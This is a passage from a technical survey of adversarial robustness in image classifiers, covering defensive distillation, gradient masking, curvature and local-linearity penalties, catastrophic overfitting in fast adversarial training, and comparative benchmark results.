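The last column also shows that a gradient penalty does not guarantee a small linearisation error. In the first two rows the error exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, so the bound could not certify any image at a budget of 0.5, even one with zero gradient. The finite-difference penalty did much better, which Finlay and Oberman attribute partly to its finite step, which also penalises some of the linearisation error.

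### Defensive distillation and the discovery of gradient masking

The best-known case of saturation is a defence that its designers thought had made the network smoother. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one. Their version, defensive distillation, uses two networks of the same size and a softmax that divides the logits by a number T, called the temperature:

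1. Train the first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Label the training images with that network's probabilities.
3. Train the second network on these labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

One test of defensive distillation used an attack that makes large changes to at most 112 pixels and aims for a chosen wrong label. Distillation at temperature T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little change in clean accuracy. A year later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped FGSM.

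Papernot and colleagues argued that for fixed logits a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels, and expected the weights to keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. Their measurements seemed to support this, since the average size of the gradient entries fell below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. But they used 32-bit numbers, which begin to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so most of these gradients had practically disappeared.

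Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, observed that a network trained at temperature T learns logits about T times larger to offset the division by T. When the temperature is then lowered to 1, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided. In their MNIST networks, training at T = 100 raised the average 1-norm of the logits from 5.8 to 482. In the one-pixel model, training at T = 10 would turn k = 1 into k = 10.

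Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack mainly by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With this change and a simpler rule for choosing pixels, the attack reached its target on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed about 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not quite fair, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network. Their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) traces the failure of several other attacks to the same rounding to zero. Attacks that worked on the logits with a suitable objective did not have this problem.

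The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applies it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. The paper's attack needs no gradients from the target. The attacker sends images to the target, trains a substitute network on the labels that come back, runs FGSM on the substitute and uses the resulting images against the target. Distilled MNIST networks resisted FGSM based on their own gradients, but images made with the substitute fooled them at every distillation temperature tested. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that distillation had destroyed the gradients that attacks need instead of reducing the model's error.

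### How common was it, and how can one detect it?

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

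One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. This encoding is a step function, so it has no useful gradient. The designers' own attack left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the step function when computing predictions but substituted a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%. Another defence randomly switched off units at test time, which made each gradient unreliable. Averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a numerical fault reduced its accuracy to 0% as well.

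Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack has more chances to climb, so it has probably got stuck.
- Transferred or query-based attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- Some accuracy survives an unlimited budget. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero.
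- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A much larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed the second symptom. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but 67% under a transferred one. The attack with the smooth ramp later reduced accuracy to 30%. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, by contrast, iterative attacks beat FGSM and white-box attacks beat transferred ones, as they should. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the network's gradients were usable.

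A defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients, so passing them is much weaker evidence of robustness than failing one is of masking. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which deals with defences that add random noise to the network.

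### Do gradient penalties mask gradients?

Critics had reason to suspect that gradient penalties cause gradient masking. Even before distillation failed, Papernot and colleagues had dismissed double backpropagation, arguing that it constrains the network only very near the training examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* went further and classed robustness to infinitesimal changes as a form of gradient masking. Part of its evidence came from MNIST networks trained on FGSM examples. When the network was trained at ε = 0.15, FGSM with ε = 0.3 succeeded on 10.1% of images if computed on the network itself and on 38.5% if transferred from a substitute. When it was trained at ε = 0.3, the two rates were 0.9% and 1.3%. This suggests that training on small perturbations can make the gradient misleading just outside the region the training covers. But the paper did not test a gradient penalty, and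 neither did Athalye and colleagues in their study of nine defences.

Unlike distillation, an explicit squared penalty does little to shrink a gradient from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴⁰, because its effect on training weakens as the gradient gets smaller. An attacker can still use a small, nonzero gradient to work out which way to move each pixel.

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the gradients of distilled and penalised networks. On MNIST, the distilled network's gradients for the correct label vanished, so its FGSM images were usually identical to the originals. But its gradients towards a chosen wrong label were enormous, and an attack that used them worked. In the penalised network, the two kinds of gradient had similar sizes, and the probabilities of the wrong labels stayed small without vanishing. The one-pixel model has the same imbalance as the distilled network. At k = 10, the gradient of its loss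 is 0.00045 for the correct label and almost 10 for the wrong label.

FGSM images computed from the penalised networks' gradients fooled those networks and every other network in the comparison. With the one-step training that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the perturbations instead became weaker. The penalised networks' result is good evidence against saturation, though gradients measured at the clean images cannot rule out a nearby kink in the loss surface.

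Finlay and Oberman looked for such hidden adversarial examples with attacks that do not depend on the gradient at the image. On each of 1,000 images, they ran PGD and three other attacks: one on the margin between classes, one that searches from further away, and one that needs only the predicted labels. They kept the closest adversarial example found. PGD found it on most images, which would be unlikely if the gradients were generally useless. But one of the other attacks came closer on a significant share of images, so using PGD alone would have overstated the networks' robustness.

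## Does penalising curvature as well close the gap?

A penalty on the input gradient g does not directly control the linearisation error, and Finlay and Oberman's bound breaks down when that error is large. CURE therefore penalises the curvature, and LLR penalises the error itself. Both are meant to match adversarial training with less computation. GradAlign adds a similar penalty to one-step adversarial training, which can otherwise lose all its robustness within a single pass through the data.

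### What adversarial training does to curvature

CURE grew out of a study of how adversarial training changes a network. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) started with ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They trained these networks for another 10 to 20 epochs (passes through the data) on adversarial examples from DeepFool. They measured the eigenvalues of the input Hessian H at 100 test images before and after this training. Each of the 3,072 eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 image gives the curvature of the loss in one direction. In the ordinary networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were small. Training on adversarial examples greatly reduced the large ones.

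The exact Hessian would be misleading here. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even right beside a sharp kink. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compared the gradients at two points a distance h apart:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

where z is a direction of length 1. This difference picks up any kink that lies between the two points.

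Lower curvature also makes single-step attacks about as effective as multi-step ones. When the loss is nearly linear, one step along the sign of the gradient does most of the damage that many steps would. At a budget of 4/255, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. After adversarial fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

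Penalising curvature is compatible with the explanation given by Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. A linear loss can be steep or gentle, and their argument concerned slopes that add up over thousands of pixels. Curvature is a separate problem because it lets the loss climb faster than the slope at the image predicts. A robust network therefore needs a slope that is small at the image and stays small nearby.

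### How curvature shortens the distance to a mistake

To relate curvature to robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treat the loss around an image as exactly quadratic. Let c be the gap between the current loss and the loss at which the prediction flips, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H. A perturbation of length r can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖r + νr²/2, with all lengths in the 2-norm. Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier:

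r ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The upper bound comes from moving the image along u, the direction of greatest curvature. The slope in that direction is |g·u|. Replacing ‖g‖ with |g·u| in the same formula gives the distance at which the loss has risen by c. The smallest fooling perturbation cannot be longer than this distance.

With a loss gap of 1, the lower bound takes these values:

| Gradient norm | Curvature 0 | Curvature 4 |
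| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 0 | No limit | 0.71 |

At a gradient norm of 1, a curvature of 4 halves the guaranteed distance. If the slope along u is 0.5, the same curvature lowers the upper bound from 2 to 0.59. The right-hand column shows why a gradient penalty alone can help less than hoped. At a curvature of 4, even removing the gradient increases the guaranteed distance only from 0.5 to 0.71.

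The two bounds are equal when g points along u. In the CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between g and u was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

The lower bound is Finlay and Oberman's condition with νε²/2 as the linearisation error, so it is reliable only where the quadratic approximation is accurate. Saturation can make this bound too large as well. In the previous section's one-pixel model with k = 10, the second derivative at the image is 0.0045 and the bound is about 17, although the decision boundary is at a distance of 1. The bound is still much closer to the true distance than the first-order estimate of 1,500.

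The bound would become a guarantee if ν limited the curvature everywhere within the budget, not just at the image. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 defence by Singla and Feizi that uses second-order information to improve provable robustness. It also lists two later curvature penalties that follow CURE's approach, one by Ma and colleagues and the other by Tsiligkaridis and Roberts.

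### CURE

Penalising the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H would discourage curvature in every direction. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z, but estimating it well takes many directions, each with its own gradient computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a single direction instead. Because the gradient tends to point where the curvature is high, they take z to be the sign of g, scaled to length 1, and penalise

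‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

They set h to 1.5 and state that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, h moves each pixel by about 0.03, which is tiny compared with a budget of 8. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the same h would move each pixel by about 7/255, which fits much better with their aim of measuring how the gradient varies over an attacker's neighbourhood.

The curvature penalty is zero for any linear loss, however steep. It still discourages steep slopes indirectly, because cross-entropy is curved. With two classes and log-odds that are linear in the pixels with weights w, the Hessian of the loss is P(1 − P) times wwᵀ, where P is the probability of the correct label. Smaller weights therefore reduce the curvature, but so does greater confidence, a weakness CURE shares with the penalty on the loss gradient.

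On CIFAR-10, the results under PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255 were:

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

CURE comes within 7.4 percentage points of adversarial training on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger one. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so the two methods also differ in training schedule. CURE needed much less computation. It fine-tuned an existing network for 20 epochs and used two backward passes to compute the penalty, whereas a strong attack takes around ten for every batch. On SVHN, at a budget of 12/255, CURE kept 28.4% accuracy, against a published 33% for adversarial training.

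The robustness does not look like gradient masking. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, left accuracy at 44.5%. PGD, the white-box attack, was therefore stronger, as expected when gradients are not masked.

CURE also reduced curvature in directions that it did not penalise, and its network's eigenvalues were very similar to those of the adversarially trained network. Low curvature therefore clearly helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the CURE network was still less accurate under attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training also controls higher-order effects, or that they had not found the best settings for CURE.

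### Local linearity regularisation

A network's gradient can agree at two chosen points and still change between or beyond them. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) therefore search the whole neighbourhood for the place where the linear approximation is worst. Their measure of local linearity is

γ(ε, x) = the maximum over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

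It is zero when the loss is exactly linear within the budget. To see how it relates to robustness, they trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with PGD, varying the number of steps in the training attack. They measured γ on the training images with a 50-step search, then tested accuracy at 8/255 under their strongest attack:

| PGD steps in training | Approximate size of γ | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
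| 1 | 10 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 46.14% |

Going from two to four steps makes a large difference, but further steps hardly matter. With one or two steps, the networks learned a loss surface so irregular that the training attack could no longer find the damaging perturbations.

By adding and subtracting g·δ, Qin and colleagues bound the change in the loss for every perturbation within the budget:

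|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ(ε, x)

The first term on the right is the change that the gradient predicts, and the second covers everything it misses. Their method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), penalises both:

L(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|g·δ*|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is furthest off. Finding it takes an inner search that works like PGD but climbs the linearisation error instead of the loss. Qin and colleagues used 10 or 15 steps on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and two on ImageNet at 4/255.

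LLR's search can find linearisation errors that CURE misses. In the previous section's example of a kink beside a flat point, the gradient at the image is zero, so CURE has no direction to move in. LLR's search starts from a random point, so it can land beyond the kink, where the linearisation error is large.

For cross-entropy, a small γ already limits the slope, for the same reason that CURE does so indirectly. Qin and colleagues derive the bound

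|g·δ| ≤ √(2γ/P)

provided that a Gauss–Newton approximation is accurate. If P = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, no allowed perturbation can have a predicted effect above 0.47. In practice, penalising the slope as well still helped. It raised accuracy under attack from 49.38% to 51.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.3% to 47.0% on ImageNet.

### How LLR compares with adversarial training

The strongest CIFAR-10 test runs a separate 200-step attack towards every wrong class, from 20 random starting points. Qin and colleagues compared it with a weaker 20-step attack on WideResNet-28-8 networks at 8/255:

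| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images. Adversarial training is 2.5 points ahead of LLR under the 20-step attack but 2.3 points behind under the strongest attack. CURE and LLR each lose about 3.1 points between the two attacks, so CURE's loss surface is about as easy for the weaker attack to search as LLR's, but CURE's accuracy is lower under both.

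Qin and colleagues trained all four networks themselves, using a smooth activation function in place of ReLU. Under the same attack, the published versions of adversarial training and CURE had accuracies of 44.54% and 37.57%. Retraining therefore improved both by more than LLR's lead over adversarial training, and they credit most of that improvement to a better learning-rate schedule. LLR's small lead on CIFAR-10 could easily depend on such choices.

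The ImageNet result is more impressive. At a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and its accuracy on clean images was 72.7% compared with 69.2%. LLR used two search steps per batch instead of 30, which cut the training time on 128 TPU cores from 36 hours to 7. The evaluation covered only the first 1,000 test images, so each accuracy under attack is uncertain by about 3 points, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 7.3. A more serious limitation is that the attack that had reversed the ranking on CIFAR-10, which targets every class, took too much compute to run on ImageNet's thousand classes.

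LLR lost its advantage at a perturbation budget of 16/255. It kept 6.1% accuracy under attack, against 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 12.9 points lower. Qin and colleagues argue that this budget is too large for a sensible test, since the attack could erase objects from a picture and add faint new ones.

### Is LLR still a gradient penalty?

LLR's training objective suggests that the method is closer to adversarial training than its name implies. If the linearisation error and the slope along δ* are both positive, the absolute values can be dropped. With λ = μ = 1, the penalties then add up to L(x + δ*) − L(x), and the whole objective is L(x + δ*), the loss on a perturbed image.

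For ImageNet at 4/255, Qin and colleagues gave the clean loss a weight of 3 and set λ = 3 and μ = 6. The objective then becomes

3·L(x + δ*) + 3·g·δ*

which is adversarial training plus a penalty on the slope in the direction of the attack. The main difference from ordinary adversarial training is the choice of δ*, which maximises the linearisation error instead of the loss.

LLR shortens the search but still needs it. With a one-step search and no slope penalty, an LLR network kept 1.6% accuracy under the strongest CIFAR-10 attack. With two steps, it kept 44.5%, while two-step adversarial training kept 0%. CURE computes a second gradient at a fixed distance from the input instead of searching, so it is still purely a gradient penalty, but unlike LLR it falls short of adversarial training.

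### Catastrophic overfitting

The 0% that Qin and colleagues measured for one-step training is an instance of catastrophic overfitting, a term Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced in 2020. A network trained on FGSM examples first becomes fairly robust, then suddenly loses its resistance to PGD while its accuracy on FGSM examples rises sharply.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked this in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Gradients that had pointed in almost the same direction across the neighbourhood became nearly perpendicular, so a single step no longer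 led to the worst perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found the same failure in an ImageNet network that had already been trained, whereas this experiment recorded it as it developed during training.

The collapse occurred even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, each a small grid of weights that slides over the image. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero brought the average cosine back up from 0.08 to 0.71.

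Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point within the budget and thought the greater variety of perturbations prevented the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but forcing every perturbation into a corner of the allowed region, where each pixel moves by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety was not essential.

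The random start helps mainly because it shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. At a budget of 8/255, the average perturbation is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM training with that smaller step kept 45.35% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts. Both runs stopped before any collapse. Random starts only postpone collapse, and at a budget of 10/255, training with them fell to 0% accuracy.

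### Aligning the gradients

GradAlign, the repair that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds to FGSM training a penalty of

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so shrinking both does nothing to reduce it. They also tried the squared gradient penalty and CURE as additions to FGSM training. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, averaged over five training runs:

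| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random starts | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM and squared gradient penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM and CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255 even the plain gradient penalty prevents the collapse, and the three penalties differ by less than a point. At 16/255 the plain penalty becomes unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points between runs, while CURE and GradAlign remain stable. Controlling how the gradient changes therefore matters more as the budget grows. None of the penalties quite matches PGD training. The gap is wider on SVHN at 8/255, where GradAlign reaches 42.08% and PGD reaches 52.08%. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and GradAlign brought no benefit.

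Used without adversarial training, GradAlign barely improved robustness. This makes sense because a linear loss has perfectly aligned gradients however steep it is. GradAlign keeps the one-step attack effective during adversarial training, which is what reduces the slope.

Gradient alignment also needs double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training, so several researchers looked for a faster method. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aligned the logits instead of the gradients and got better results in half the time. They then found that they could drop the alignment and just add noise to the images.

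*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) added LLR's linearisation error to one-step training, without the long search. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the basic version kept 49.6% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, against 46.8% for GradAlign, and took less than half as long per epoch. Under AutoAttack, the lead shrank to 0.2 points (44.3% against 44.1%). The best version, which also stops the training loss from falling too low, reached 45.8%, below the 46.4% of ten-step TRADES.

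Sivashankar's *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concluded from experiments with a simple network that high local linearity might be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting, but that a network can also avoid it without high local linearity.

### How researchers handle the collapse now

Researchers still describe the cause in different ways. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsing network almost completely forgets the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a planted trigger. Teymourian and colleagues found that a collapsed network resists FGSM at some step sizes but not at others. One network trained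 at 8/255 resisted it well at 6/255 but poorly at 2/255, so it had overfitted to perturbations of a particular size.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods with the same networks and training schedule, three times each. A selection of their results at 8/255 shows how the repairs compare:

| Training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, minutes | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, minutes |
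| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 | 19.77% | 476 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 49 | 10.20% | 255 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 | 19.88% | 191 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 | 17.87% | 599 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 32 | 18.79% | 136 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 49 | 18.81% | 321 |

N-FGSM is one-step training with stronger random noise, and it matches GradAlign in about a third of the time on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, GradAlign takes longer than the PGD training it was meant to replace. ELLE penalises departures from local linearity. Its CIFAR-10 results have a standard deviation of 25 points, about what one collapsed run in three would produce. NuAT, which penalises differences between clean and attacked predictions, does well on CIFAR-10 but badly on Tiny-ImageNet. LIET, which removes label information during training, ranks high, but Pan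 and Yao helped to develop it, so independent confirmation would be useful.

These figures probably understate the danger of collapse, because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD. This allows plain FGSM training to score 37.28% on CIFAR-10.

A method that works on the standard datasets can still fail elsewhere. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM and 35.54% for their own method, SORA, which they ran with the same settings on every dataset. SORA adjusts the length of the attack step to the curvature of the loss. One-step training already computes a gradient to build the attack, and the weight update can supply another at the attacked image with almost no extra computation. If the slope along the attack direction is the same at both points, the loss is close to linear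 and SORA uses its longest step, 16/255. If the slope has halved, it uses about 10/255. To save time, SORA applies the new step length to the next batch. On CIFAR-10 it nearly always chose the longest step, so that dataset hardly tests the adjustment.

The most recent repair acts on the weights. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network every 100 batches as it collapsed. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones destroyed about three quarters of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so minimising the loss did little to reverse the collapse.

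Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without this rule and none did with it. The runs with the rule averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with weight averaging, and needed about half the computation. Four runs are too few to show that the problem has gone, as Pan acknowledges, and the timing of the reset matters. With a threshold of 10 points, one run reset an epoch later and finished at 7.94%.

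Resetting does not stop plain FGSM training from failing, because the average eventually drifts there too. Pan's base method also penalises the squared difference between the logits of the clean and the attacked image, which is a finite-difference version of a gradient penalty in the direction of the attack. The clean image has to be one of the two points. When Pan measured the difference from the attack's random starting point instead, the network learned to be flat only in the direction the attack used, and it lost its robustness.

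## What happened when regularised networks met stronger attacks?

In the first tests, which used weak attacks, gradient penalties seemed to work as well as adversarial training or better. As attacks improved between 2017 and 2020, adversarial training became the more effective defence. Most of the penalised networks tested against the stronger attacks kept part of their robustness, but two related defences lost nearly all of theirs.

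### One-step attacks, 2017

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation on MNIST, on greyscale versions of the SVHN house numbers and on notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. For each dataset they trained four versions of a small convolutional network: one with no defence, one with defensive distillation, one trained on a mix of clean images and FGSM images with ε = 0.3, and one with the squared gradient penalty. They then ran FGSM on each network and tested all four networks on the resulting images, so each network faced one white-box attack and three transferred ones.

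The penalised networks did very well on adversarial images generated using the other networks. FGSM training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in that training, and the penalty was generally better at larger ε. Ross and Doshi-Velez found the same pattern with a targeted version of FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label (for digits, often the next digit up).

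Although the penalised networks did well against transferred images, Ross and Doshi-Velez remark that they "seem vulnerable" to white-box attacks. Gradient masking was not the cause. The images that fooled the penalised networks also fooled every other network, so an attacker who suspects a gradient penalty could train their own penalised network and transfer attacks from it. Resistance to transferred images therefore offers little protection.

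The comparison with adversarial training was also biased towards the penalty. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose λ by accuracy on transferred FGSM images, while keeping clean accuracy to at least 97% of its usual level, so they had tuned the penalty for the kind of test in which it did best. They compared it with one-step adversarial training, which can fail completely against PGD. Their conclusion that the penalty adds at least as much robustness as adversarial training is therefore too strong. Their finding that the two defences can work together is more useful. On SVHN, a network trained with both did best against white-box FGSM and against images transferred from unpenalised networks.

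### Did the mistakes look reasonable?

Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran two iterative attacks that push images towards a chosen label. One repeats targeted FGSM in small steps. The other, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), changes the most influential pixels one or two at a time. They did not report accuracy for these attacks because the images altered to fool penalised networks often looked more like the target digit than the original one, so classifying them as the target digit is arguably not a mistake.

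To check this impression, they asked 11 people to label altered images. Each person saw ten images from each of three networks and entered the two most plausible labels for each image. A network's mistake counted as reasonable if the person entered the attacker's label as either choice or found the image unrecognisable.

| Network | Attacker's label first, MNIST | Attacker's label first, SVHN | Reasonable mistake, MNIST | Reasonable mistake, SVHN |
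| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |

The penalised networks made the most reasonable mistakes on both datasets, but the evidence is weak. The differences in reasonable mistakes between the undefended and penalised networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Counting unrecognisable images as reasonable mistakes is also odd, because an attack that ruins a picture then scores as well as one that turns it into a convincing new digit. The study did not include an adversarially trained network, and its penalised networks used the certainty-sensitivity variant instead of ordinary double backpropagation.

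A larger study of this kind could show that an attacker has to change the visible content of an image, but it still would not measure robust accuracy, which depends on how often an attack succeeds within a given budget.

### DeepFool and the Jacobian penalty, 2018

DeepFool is a harder test than FGSM because it searches iteratively for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. At each step, it treats the decision boundaries as flat, moves the image to the closest one and recomputes the gradients, until the label changes. It estimates the distance to a boundary by dividing the gap between two logits by the slope of that gap, so multiplying all of a network's logits by a constant does not make the network look more robust.

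Jakubovitz and Giryes used DeepFool to compare the Jacobian penalty with other defences. They divided the 2-norm of each successful perturbation by the 2-norm of the image and averaged the result:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 20.7% | 1.21% |
| FGSM training | 22.4% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 23.4% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 29.0% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.2% | 3.42% |
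| Jacobian penalty and FGSM training | 36.3% | 6.03% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the undefended network throughout. The two penalties on logits did better than the penalty on the loss gradient, as one would expect if confidence shrinks the loss gradient even where the logits remain sensitive to the input. The Jacobian penalty also performed best under FGSM on both datasets. Under JSMA it performed best on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes suggest this is because their penalty controls the 2-norm, while JSMA is designed to change as few pixels as possible.

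These networks were never tested against PGD, although Mądry and colleagues had published it the year before. A rough calculation suggests that a budget of 8/255 would have been a serious problem on CIFAR-10. For an image whose values are all 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, DeepFool's average perturbation of 3.42% has a 2-norm of about 0.95. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a 2-norm of 1.74, nearly twice as large. However, DeepFool may concentrate its changes on a few pixels, so its perturbations need not fit within 8/255. FGSM training was also a weak baseline here, since it barely improved on ordinary training.

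### Four attacks on a thousand images, 2019

Finlay and Oberman ran a much tougher evaluation using four attacks, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, Boundary and LogBarrier. They also used this test to look for hidden adversarial examples. An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks fooled the network within the budget. The penalised networks in the table were trained with a squared 1-norm penalty, computed with finite differences, and the adversarially trained ones with seven PGD steps. All percentages are error rates, so lower is better.

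| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Training hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.22 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 |

Under attacks of 8/255, the network trained with the stronger penalty classified 41.3% of images correctly, compared with about 1% for the undefended network. It also made far fewer errors on clean images than the network trained on attacks of that size, and it took less than half as long to train.

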